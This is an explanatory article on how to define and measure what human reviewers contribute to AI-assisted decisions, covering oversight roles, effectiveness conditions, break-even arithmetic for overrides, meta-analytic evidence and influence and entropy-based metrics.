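# How to model and measure what human oversight contributes to AI-assisted decisions

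## What it means to treat oversight as an influence on a decision

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system's outputs or actions and has the power to change, stop or reject them. Examples include a radiologist checking the regions that software has marked on a scan, a council officer signing off automated benefit decisions, and an operator watching a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. Organisations use oversight to catch mistakes, and in some fields the law requires it. But the final decision depends on both the software's output and what the person knew and did, and someone who sees only the final decisions cannot separate the two contributions.

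One way to separate them is to treat oversight as an influence on the basis for a decision. The evaluator then asks how the decision would have differed if the reviewer had known something else, or nothing. Answering this question about cause and information requires a little notation.

### The basic setting

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a single case, such as a patient who may have a disease, with a few variables. The true state of the case is uncertain. The physician has some information about it from training, tests and the consultation (the patient looks fatigued, say). The AI produces its own signal, perhaps by comparing the patient with many past records. The physician sees both and decides, and how good the result is depends on the decision and the true state.

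| Symbol | Meaning | In the diagnosis example |
|---|---|---|
| Y | True state of the case | Whether the patient has the disease |
| A | The AI's output | "Disease" or "no disease" |
| H | The reviewer's own information | Training, test results, what the patient looked like |
| J | The judgement the reviewer would reach from H alone | A diagnosis noted down before opening the AI's |
| D | The final decision | The diagnosis that goes on the record |
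| S(D, Y) | The payoff from decision D when the truth is Y | High for a correct diagnosis, lowest for a missed disease |

The rule D = δ(H, A) describes how the reviewer actually turns the two pieces of information, H and A, into a decision, D. The reviewer may not make the best use of them, and Amin and colleagues build their model around that possibility.

An evaluator can compare three decision systems on the same cases: the human alone, with average payoff E[S(J, Y)]; the AI alone, with E[S(A, Y)]; and the human with AI, with E[S(D, Y)]. If every mistake is equally serious, these averages are accuracy rates. In medicine they usually aren't, because missing a tumour is worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. A reviewer who misses fewer tumours but orders more unnecessary scans can raise the average payoff while lowering accuracy.

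H and A may also overlap. If the physician and the software have both read the same blood test, the physician's confidence in that test is not an independent opinion. Amin and colleagues are mainly interested in what the AI adds to a human, so they define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the human already has. For oversight, we instead need to know what information the reviewer has that the AI lacks.

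### Epistemic influence

Epistemic influence is the change that a reviewer's information and judgement make to the basis for a decision, as distinct from the reviewer's formal authority over it. If the decision D never changes when the reviewer's information H varies and the AI's output A is held fixed, the reviewer has no epistemic influence, however senior they are. The simplest such decision rule is δ(H, A) = A, where the reviewer approves every AI output.

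Because the definition concerns what would have happened, a list of reversed decisions captures only part of oversight's influence. When a physician checks the scan, agrees with the AI's diagnosis and confirms it, the output stays the same. But she would have rejected the diagnosis if the scan had looked different, so it now depends partly on her reading. A colleague who confirms the same diagnosis without checking it produces an identical record.

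Influence also doesn't have to improve decisions. A loan officer who distrusts applicants from one district without good reason, and rejects them against the AI's advice, has a lot of influence. The decisions now depend on the officer's prejudice as well as the AI's output, and are probably worse as a result.

"Epistemic influence" describes an approach and is not a settled technical term. Researchers who study oversight more often use the terms "reliance", "epistemic access" or "value of information", each of which covers part of the idea. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), which studies students solving problems in groups, uses "epistemic influence" in a different sense, to describe whose ideas a group takes up. It cites organisational research in which this depends more on social status than on expertise. In both senses, how much someone influences a decision is a poor guide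 to how much they know.

### How authority and influence come apart

Suppose a benefits officer can overrule any refusal that an AI recommends. Her screen shows the recommendation and a summary of the claimant's file, which the AI also wrote. The AI has misread a payslip, and the summary repeats the error. Unless the figure looks absurd, she has no reason to use her authority to overrule the AI. Almost everything she knows about the claimant came from the AI, so her oversight adds next to nothing to the decision. Showing her the payslip would help, because she could then check the figure herself.

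Lack of time has the same effect as lack of information. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off payment denials generated by an algorithm called PxDx. A former Cigna doctor told the news organisation ProPublica, in remarks carried by CBS News, that they did so in batches without reviewing individual claims: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, ProPublica reported more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, on which doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is too little time to read a medical file, so the doctors' medical knowledge can have had very little to do with the denials, whether or not they were correct.

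Cigna's plans say a medical director must decide what is medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met this requirement. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, holding that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. He was interpreting a contract and ruled only partly in the patients' favor, but his reasoning depends on the same distinction between signing a decision and making it.

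Sometimes the reviewer has the information and the time, but the workflow discourages using them. Privacy International, a campaign group, examined documents on an algorithm that recommends immigration enforcement cases to officials at the UK Home Office. Officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They keep the formal power to reject, but using it takes extra work, which officials with backlogs and targets have an obvious reason to avoid.

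A high rate of agreement with a machine does not by itself show that people are deferring to it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), discusses HART, a British police tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. The EDPS treats this as a case of people deferring to a machine, which some authors call "quasi-automation". The EDPS may well be right, but officers who weighed each case carefully and found the scores mostly sensible would also have agreed frequently, and an agreement rate cannot distinguish them from officers who deferred.

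Oversight can also fail to influence a decision when the overseers have knowledge but no power. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group could not alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. There was therefore no path from the group's H to D, regardless of what its members knew.

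### In the loop and on the loop

People often use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely to describe a reviewer's role. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the phrases by the reviewer's causal role. A reviewer is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the reviewer can step in from outside to prevent, modify or override one. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

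A person is in the loop if the computer acts only once they approve, and on the loop if it acts unless they veto within, say, thirty seconds. The two arrangements can look almost alike on a screen. A mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become, so the Cigna doctors were in the loop for every denial they signed. Making a person's approval necessary for a decision evidently does not guarantee anything about the decision's content.

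Whether a person is on the loop or in the loop determines what "AI alone" means when measuring oversight. When a person is on the loop, the AI's output takes effect unless they intervene, so the evaluator can compare that output directly with what happened. If the person is in the loop instead, nothing happens until they approve it, and the evaluator has to construct the AI-alone outcome by treating each recommendation as though it had taken effect without approval.

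An on-the-loop overseer who watches closely but has no reason to intervene makes no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux nonetheless consider such vigilance a large part of effective oversight, because the overseer would have stopped a defective output. This is hard to measure because logs of ordinary operation don't show what the overseer would have done. Finding out requires observing how the overseer responds when a defective output arrives.

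The timing of oversight limits what a case-by-case comparison can measure. A person who monitors the system live can change the current decision. Someone who reads last week's logs can change only later decisions, by adjusting settings or asking for the system to be retrained, and someone who sets the system's permissions beforehand limits which decisions it can make. Comparing A with D for each case measures only the live reviewer's effect. Measuring the other two effects requires comparing whole systems, before and after the change or with and without the limits.

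Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for the on-the-loop role. They argue that a person the process needs in order to run is part of it and may lack the distance to supervise it, though they accept that one person can hold both roles. The wider sense is more useful for measurement because the strict one would leave out the people who approve each output, whose contribution is often the most in doubt.

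### Independent judgement and judgement that the AI has shaped

Two people in the same causal position can still differ in where their judgement comes from. Baum and Laux call a case "complementary" when the human and the machine each reach a view and then combine the two, and "hybrid" when the human reasons using the machine's representations. The term "complementary" is easy to confuse with complementarity, which means that the human with AI does better than either alone, so "independent" and "AI-shaped" are safer labels.

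Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by other means. A judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the case file could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only because an augmented-reality display draws them could not. A clinician who has worked with a hospital's early-warning system for so long that she has come to think about risk in its terms falls between the two. She may still be reasoning in those terms when she overrides an alert, which makes her override a less independent check than it appears. Baum and Laux say that the distinction is a matter of degree, and that where a given person falls is an empirical question.

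Their example of the judge is weaker than it appears, because the judge may well not have reached an independent view, even if it was possible in principle. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same scene to illustrate anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later estimates towards it. A judge who has seen a high risk score is more likely to find the defendant high-risk, and notices more of the evidence that fits the score.

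The remedy when measuring oversight is to record J before the reviewer sees A. Sterz and colleagues mention this order as a possible protection against anchoring. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, need it for a different reason, because their measures compare the final decision with both the AI's recommendation and the human's own prior prediction. Without that prediction, a reviewer who agreed with the AI all along can't be distinguished from one who changed her mind. Recording it takes time, and committing to a view first may change how a reviewer works if she normally starts with the AI's answer.

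### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues take the aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person would need to meet to achieve it.

*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that nobody will consider.

*Epistemic access* means understanding the situation well enough for the task. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to.

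*Self-control* means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion removes it, and boredom can too. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails even if the person is willing and the button works.

*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could have the other three in full and use them to disadvantage applicants of colour.

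Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to intervene is therefore not morally responsible for the failure, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility. But *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how people without the means to supervise a system tend to become "moral crumple zones", better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

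The four conditions also fed into a wider effort to define human oversight. In the summer of 2025, researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The meeting's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), defines human oversight as a human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, with the aim of sufficiently reducing risks. A follow-up from the same group, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), links monitoring to epistemic access and intervention to causal power. It also proposes that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe.

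Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by four conditions the person must meet, while Gaube and colleagues assess it by outcomes. These approaches can give different results. A knowledgeable, alert and well-meaning reviewer may work with an AI so accurate that her rare interventions do more harm than good, and a careless reviewer may look effective in a month when the AI made no serious mistakes. Outcomes are the better measure if there are enough cases to even out the luck. The four conditions are more useful afterwards, for finding out why outcomes are poor.

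### What a measurement can test

Of the four conditions, causal power is the easiest to check. An evaluator can enter an override and see whether the outcome changes. Epistemic access can be tested through its results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) proposes studies in which reviewers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect erroneous outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. The paper contrasts this with a checklist, on which an auditor might tick that a stop button exists and that the reviewer has had training. A checklist takes little effort, but an organisation can tick every box even if its reviewers catch no errors.

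Evaluators mostly cannot measure a reviewer's self-control or fitting intentions directly. Detection that falls off towards the end of a shift suggests fatigue, and overrides that fall mainly on one group of applicants suggest bias, but both are inferences from patterns. An evaluator cannot tell from a single low detection score whether the reviewer lacked the information, the attention or the will. Langer, Lazar and Baum also list things that are hard to design any test for, such as whether a reviewer understands an AI's limitations or stays aware of the pull to over-trust it. Whether a decision was fair is also hard to test, because fairness has several definitions that no decision can satisfy together. Where nobody can establish Y, the payoff S(D, Y) has no agreed value. The evaluator can still measure how far the reviewer moved the decision, but not whether the move was an improvement.

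Measuring what a reviewer contributes involves four questions. Each requires different data, and answering one does not answer the others. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 900 of them correctly, and a reviewer reverses 67.

1. **How far does the human move the decision?** The 67 reversals are a first answer, and it takes only a record of A and D to count them. The influence behind the other 933 decisions, which the reviewer let stand, is harder to see.
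2. **What does the human know?** The reviewer's information may reveal something about Y that the AI's output does not. This is separate from the first question, because a reviewer can know a good deal and never act on it, or act often on nothing.
3. **Does the human improve the result?** This takes the true state of the cases, or a good substitute for it, so that the evaluator can set the payoff from D against the payoff from A.
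4. **Why does the result fall short of what it could be?** The reviewer may lean on the AI too much or too little overall. Or the amount may be about right and the choice of cases wrong, with reversals landing on sound outputs while bad ones pass. Guo and colleagues separate these two losses, and doing so takes the judgement J that the reviewer recorded before seeing the AI's answer.

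## Counting what a reviewer adds and takes away

The simplest way to measure a reviewer's contribution is to score the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI on the same cases. Otherwise, a reviewer who gets harder cases than the AI will look worse by comparison. The evaluator also needs to know the right answer to every case, which is easy in an experiment but harder at a bank, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

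Each pair of systems answers a different question. The human with AI against the human alone shows whether the AI helps the person. The human alone against the AI alone shows which to pick if only one of them can do the job. To find out what oversight adds, the evaluator compares the human with AI against the AI alone. The difference is the reviewer's net contribution:

net contribution = E[S(D, Y)] − E[S(A, Y)]

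Complementarity is a stricter standard because it requires the human with AI to beat whichever of the two does better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this "synergy" and calls an improvement on the human alone "augmentation". Complementarity is the same as a positive net contribution when the AI is better alone, but when the human is better, the net contribution can be positive without complementarity. Suppose a doctor is right 85% of the time alone, but only 80% of the time after seeing the answers of an AI that is right 70% of the time. Her net contribution is ten percentage points, but the hospital would do better without the AI.

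*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Clinicians averaged 75% on diagnostic cases with traditional resources, 82% with an AI when they gave their own assessment first, and 85% when the AI gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%. A hospital deciding whether to give its clinicians the AI would look at the gain of 7 to 10 points over traditional resources. To decide whether clinicians should make the final decision, it would compare clinicians working with the AI to the AI alone. They scored 5 to 8 points lower, and although that difference was not statistically significant, nothing in the trial suggests that they improved on the AI.

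### The break-even rule

In the running example of 1,000 decisions, the reviewer's 67 reversals divide as follows.

| | AI was right (900) | AI was wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer lets it stand | 873 stay right | 60 stay wrong |
| Reviewer reverses it | 27 become wrong | 40 become right |

The final decisions are right in 873 + 40 = 913 cases, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.3%. The override rate is 6.7%, and 60% of the overrides are right (40 of 67). The reviewer's catch rate is 40% and her false rejection rate is 3%.

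That is a net gain of 13 decisions, but with only 67 overrides, chance alone can easily shift the balance by 16 in either direction. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a net loss of 3 to a net gain of 29.

To see when a reviewer helps, write a for the AI's accuracy, c for the catch rate and f for the false rejection rate. She fixes a share c(1 − a) of all cases and spoils a share f·a, so

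net contribution = c(1 − a) − f·a

and she improves accuracy only if c(1 − a) > f·a. Here 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040, which is more than 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027. Solving for a shows that this reviewer helps any AI whose accuracy is below c/(c + f), or about 93%. (With more than two possible answers, the reviewer may reject a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one, so only rejections that end in the right answer count as fixes.)

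If the AI is instead right 98% of the time and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, she fixes 8 of only 20 errors and spoils about 29 of 980 correct outputs. Accuracy falls from 98% to about 95.9%, and only about one override in five is right. Even if she caught all 20 errors, she would still lower accuracy, because she would spoil 29 correct outputs. To break even while fixing 8 errors, she would have to cut her false rejection rate from 3% to about 0.8%. In practice both rates would probably change along with the AI, since they depend on her skill and on how readily she objects.

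*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a formal version of the rule. It assumes that the AI is more accurate than the human, and that any answer they independently agree on becomes the final decision. Under these assumptions, the combination is more accurate than either alone if and only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how often doctors who are right in 80% of cases could tell which outputs of a 90% accurate AI are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, then in 100 cases the doctor will be right and the AI wrong 8 times, and the reverse will happen 18 times. A doctor who always follows her own judgment therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. But even though she is less accurate than the AI, she can still help if she has some way of telling the 8 cases from the 18, perhaps because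 she knows when she is guessing.

The Bayesian model of Amin and colleagues has a similar ceiling. Above a certain level of AI capability, bypassing the human is better because the losses from misusing the AI's advice outweigh what the human adds. The ceiling is lower when the human and the AI have more information in common.

### When some errors cost more than others

If fixing an error brings benefit B and spoiling a correct output does harm C, the break-even rule becomes c(1 − a)B > f·a·C. With the 98% accurate AI, the reviewer who lowered accuracy is still worth having if B is more than about 3.7 times C.

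One value for B and one for C is usually too crude, since a reviewer can fix and create both kinds of error. Suppose the decisions are diagnoses, and a false alarm does one unit of harm while a missed disease does ten. Of the reviewer's 8 fixes, say 6 were missed diseases and 2 were false alarms. Of the 29 correct outputs she spoils, 28 were "no disease" and 1 was "disease". Missed diseases fall by 5, which removes 50 units of harm, and false alarms rise by 26, which adds 26. Her review reduces total harm by 24 units, even though it lowers accuracy by two points.

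A few cases can change this result. If 5 of the 29 spoiled outputs were correct "disease" calls, missed diseases fall by only 1 and false alarms rise by 22, a net loss of 12 units. An evaluator therefore needs to count the two kinds of error separately and to choose, before seeing the counts, how heavily to weight a missed disease against a false alarm, because some weighting will make almost any reviewer look good.

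Vaccaro and colleagues recommend composite measures of this sort for fields such as radiology and bail. They point out that a person may be worth including even when the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, if the person reduces the number of rare but very harmful errors.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The same paper is the standard reference on whether combinations of humans and AI work. It covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly of AI that was not generative, so it is now a historical record. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Every experiment had to measure humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small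 samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Human with AI against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

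The last row is the most relevant to oversight. Where the AI alone did better than the human alone, the AI is the baseline, so −0.54 is the human's average net contribution, meaning that people made the AI's results worse on average. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, adding people lowered the AI's accuracy on one task and raised it on another. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. At classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, though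 they did not test this.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. But results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular arrangement. The overall loss may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

### What later studies found

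The shrinkage did not continue with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the newer experiments, and its October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is −0.20 without outlying experiments. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation across studies that also differed in other ways.

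Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

Clinical studies are similarly inconclusive. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone in studies that tested clinicians alone, the model alone, and the two together. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the odds of success for assisted physicians were 1.24 times those for the AI alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, which is too wide to rule out a large benefit or a large loss.

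Other studies found clear gains from combining people and AI. In a stock-ordering experiment, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who had the final say over a language model's recommendations scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the human alone and the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, although that model dates from 2024. In fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's, and the combined ratings were better than either source alone. That study combined separate judgements, and nobody reviewed the AI's output.

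### How much room there was to improve

A reviewer can correct the AI only when it is wrong, and she is unlikely to do so if she would have made the same mistake. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures this room for improvement as "opportunity", the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong. It defines "risk" as the share where the AI is right and the human is wrong. The AI's accuracy plus the opportunity is the accuracy of a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever the human or the AI has it.

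In some studies, people had very little opportunity to improve on the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The test excluded one set of questions because the AI already got 98.3% of them right. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have added more on the specialist questions.

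Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both the AI and people make mistakes. On 3,957 items related to AI safety, the AI scored 65.3% and groups of three people scored 62.5%. The risk was 15.5% and the opportunity was 12.7%. A perfect chooser would have gained the full opportunity and scored 78.0%. But across 260 configurations, even the best real policy for each scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source.

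Showing people the AI's suggestions seemed to use up the opportunity. When raters saw three candidate answers from the AI, their overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items the AI got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the items the AI got right it rose by about seven points. The raters had come to make more of the AI's mistakes, which is the opposite of what a reviewer is for. (This compares groups of raters and does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop.)

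Another objection is that the experiments themselves limited how well people could perform. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave participants about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When participants received both feedback and explanations from the AI, human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or AI alone (g = 0.30, with an interval that includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, combinations did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and colleagues' argument that many experiments gave participants no way to identify the right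 answer, so even a perfectly rational person would have failed.

This is a good reason not to conclude that people cannot improve on an AI. It is a weaker defence of existing oversight, because many workplace reviewers also never learn whether their overrides were right. The evidence on feedback is correlational, since none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally.

Human knowledge can evidently be valuable even when a reviewer fails to use it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that groups combining clinicians and AI models were more accurate than either alone because the two make different errors. However, this result came from pooled diagnoses, and a single doctor approving an AI's output has no such pool to draw on.

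### Override rates, agreement rates and review times

Organisations often report how frequently reviewers override the AI, because they can calculate this rate without knowing the right answers. But the override rate is a poor measure of net contribution. In the running example, the 67 overrides could all have been fixes, giving an accuracy of 96.7%, or all mistakes, giving 83.3%. For yes-or-no decisions, the agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it is an equally poor measure.

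The gap is just as visible in real data. Campagner and colleagues publish counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The figures below, calculated from those counts, compare studies with similar override rates.

| Task | Override rate | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
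| Knee MRI | 29% | 203 | 249 | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| Spinal X-ray | 28% | 55 | 25 | 77.8% | 88.2% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 22% | 414 | 702 | 83.5% | 77.9% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 21% | 546 | 360 | 80.0% | 84.2% |

Campagner and colleagues blame the failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But the knee radiologists caught two-thirds of the AI's errors, which suggests they were still willing to correct it. They reduced overall accuracy because they also rejected a fifth of its correct outputs, which were four times as common as its errors.

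An override rate also doesn't show which errors people correct. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which 292 students predicted other people's maths scores and could adjust a recommended figure. For numerical estimates like these, net contribution is the fall in average error after adjustment, and in this experiment the error rose. The students were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and tended to make smaller changes when they did.

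Review time is informative only at extremes, such as the Cigna doctors' 1.2 seconds per denial. Shi and colleagues found that people were not consistently more accurate even when they spent substantially more time on each item.

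## Measuring how far the human moves the decision

An override rate gives some idea of how far a reviewer moves decisions, but it cannot show whether she improves them. Such measures of influence are useful where nobody ever learns the right answer. All of them need a record of the AI's output A and the final decision D. Some also need J, the judgement the reviewer reached before seeing A.

An evaluator can measure how far the person moved the decision from the AI's output, or how far the AI moved the person from what they would have decided alone. Most measures from research on advice are of the second kind. They still matter for oversight, because a reviewer who defers to the AI whenever she disagrees with it leaves its output unchanged.

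### Moving towards the AI's advice

For numerical decisions, the standard measure is the weight of advice, which the psychologists Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997:

weight of advice = |D − J| / |A − J|

Suppose a social worker thinks a client needs 20 hours of care a week, the AI recommends 10, and she settles on 12. She has moved 8 of the 10 hours towards the AI, so the weight of advice is 0.8. A related measure, the weight of own estimate, is |A − D| / |A − J|, where A is the AI's recommendation, D is her decision and J is her own initial estimate. Here it is 0.2. It measures oversight more directly because it shows how far she pulled the AI's figure towards her own.

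Neither ratio is defined when the person and the AI agree from the start. The absolute values also hide the direction of movement. If the social worker reacted against the AI and settled on 28 hours, the weight of advice would again be 0.8. Leaving out the absolute values fixes this, giving −0.8.

Yes-or-no decisions have no halfway point, so researchers use the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each overrode 67 of 1,000 outputs, as in the running example. Ana disagreed with the AI on 67 cases before seeing its answers and kept her view every time. Ben disagreed on 300 and switched to the AI's answer on 233 of them. Ana's switch fraction is 0% and Ben's is 78%, but their override rates are the same, so only the record of J distinguishes them.

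### The influence metrics of 2026

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for this kind of data. Four of them, including the next three, can be calculated without knowing the right answers. Percent of agreement is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer. Dominance strength is the share of all cases in which the person changes their answer after seeing the AI's, and deference strength is the share in which they change it to match.

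The fourth, the Influence Index, is the rise in agreement with the AI between J and D, adjusted for chance. If yes and no are equally common, two people who answer at random will agree on half of all cases, so the adjustment converts 50% agreement to 0 and 100% agreement to 1. Ben's agreement with the AI rises from 70% to 93.3%, or from 0.40 to 0.87 after the adjustment, so his Influence Index is 0.47. Ana's is 0.

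Campagner and colleagues applied the metrics to four medical experiments in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

| Task | Final agreement with AI | Answers changed | Answers changed to match AI | Influence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 8% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Spinal X-ray | 72% | 24% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Knee MRI | 71% | 6% | 3% | 0.00 |

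The knee radiologists and the spinal orthopaedists agreed with the AI about equally often, but the orthopaedists changed four times as many answers. When the radiologists agreed with the AI, they had mostly reached the same diagnosis before seeing its answer. The AI probably had some effect on them, since the index was positive in every reported subgroup, from 0.03 to 0.18. That is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of zero.

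Following wrong advice raises the index just as much as following right advice, so the index cannot show which clinicians benefited most from the AI, although Campagner and colleagues also say it does.

For that purpose they offer another metric, "appropriate influence", which does require knowing the right answers. It starts with the share of cases in which the person responded well to the AI, for example by accepting a correction or keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, the case counts only if the person's confidence rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. The metric then compares this share with what chance would produce. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than chance.

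Three of the four experiments had negative scores, including −0.22 for the spinal X-rays, even though seeing the AI's advice roughly doubled those orthopaedists' odds of being right. This may be because the chance calculation assumes that confidence is as likely to rise as to fall, with no allowance for it staying the same. The score therefore falls when an orthopaedist is right, sees that the AI agrees and feels no more certain than before. Until someone fixes this, a negative value is weak evidence that people are using an AI badly.

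### Entropy and the responsibility score

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents the most developed measure that starts from the AI alone. It quantifies how much of a system's behaviour comes from the person in it. Douer and Meyer use "responsibility" to mean causal contribution, not duty or blame.

Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

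H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

(This H is standard notation, unrelated to the H that stands for a reviewer's information.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

The responsibility score is the share of the uncertainty about the final decision that remains for someone who knows everything about the AI's side of the process:

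responsibility = H(D | the AI's variables) / H(D)

The AI's variables are its measurements, the probabilities it calculated and the action it chose. The score is 0 if these variables completely determine the decision, leaving no uncertainty, and 1 if the decision is statistically independent of them, so that knowing them doesn't help predict it.

In the running example, suppose the AI says "yes" and "no" equally often and the reviewer overrides 6.7% of each. Someone guessing her decisions without seeing the AI's outputs faces 1 bit of uncertainty per case. With the outputs, the guesser is right 93.3% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

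−0.067 log₂ 0.067 − 0.933 log₂ 0.933 ≈ 0.35 bits

so her score is about 0.35. This doesn't mean that she made 35% of the decisions. Entropy rises steeply at first, so an override rate of 1% gives a score of 0.08 and a rate of 20% gives 0.72. The score also depends on how common each answer is. If the AI said "yes" in only 5% of cases, as a fraud detector might, the same 6.7% override rate would give a score of 0.71. Two organisations with different caseloads therefore can't compare their scores directly.

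### Why influence is not value

A reviewer who reversed a random 6.7% of the outputs would also score 0.35. But he would correct only about 7 of the AI's 100 errors and reverse about 60 of its 900 correct outputs, so accuracy would fall from 90% to about 84.6%. The original reviewer raised it to 91.3%. The formula counts everything that the AI's variables don't explain as the person's contribution, whether it comes from knowledge, prejudice or chance, so the score doesn't measure the person's net contribution.

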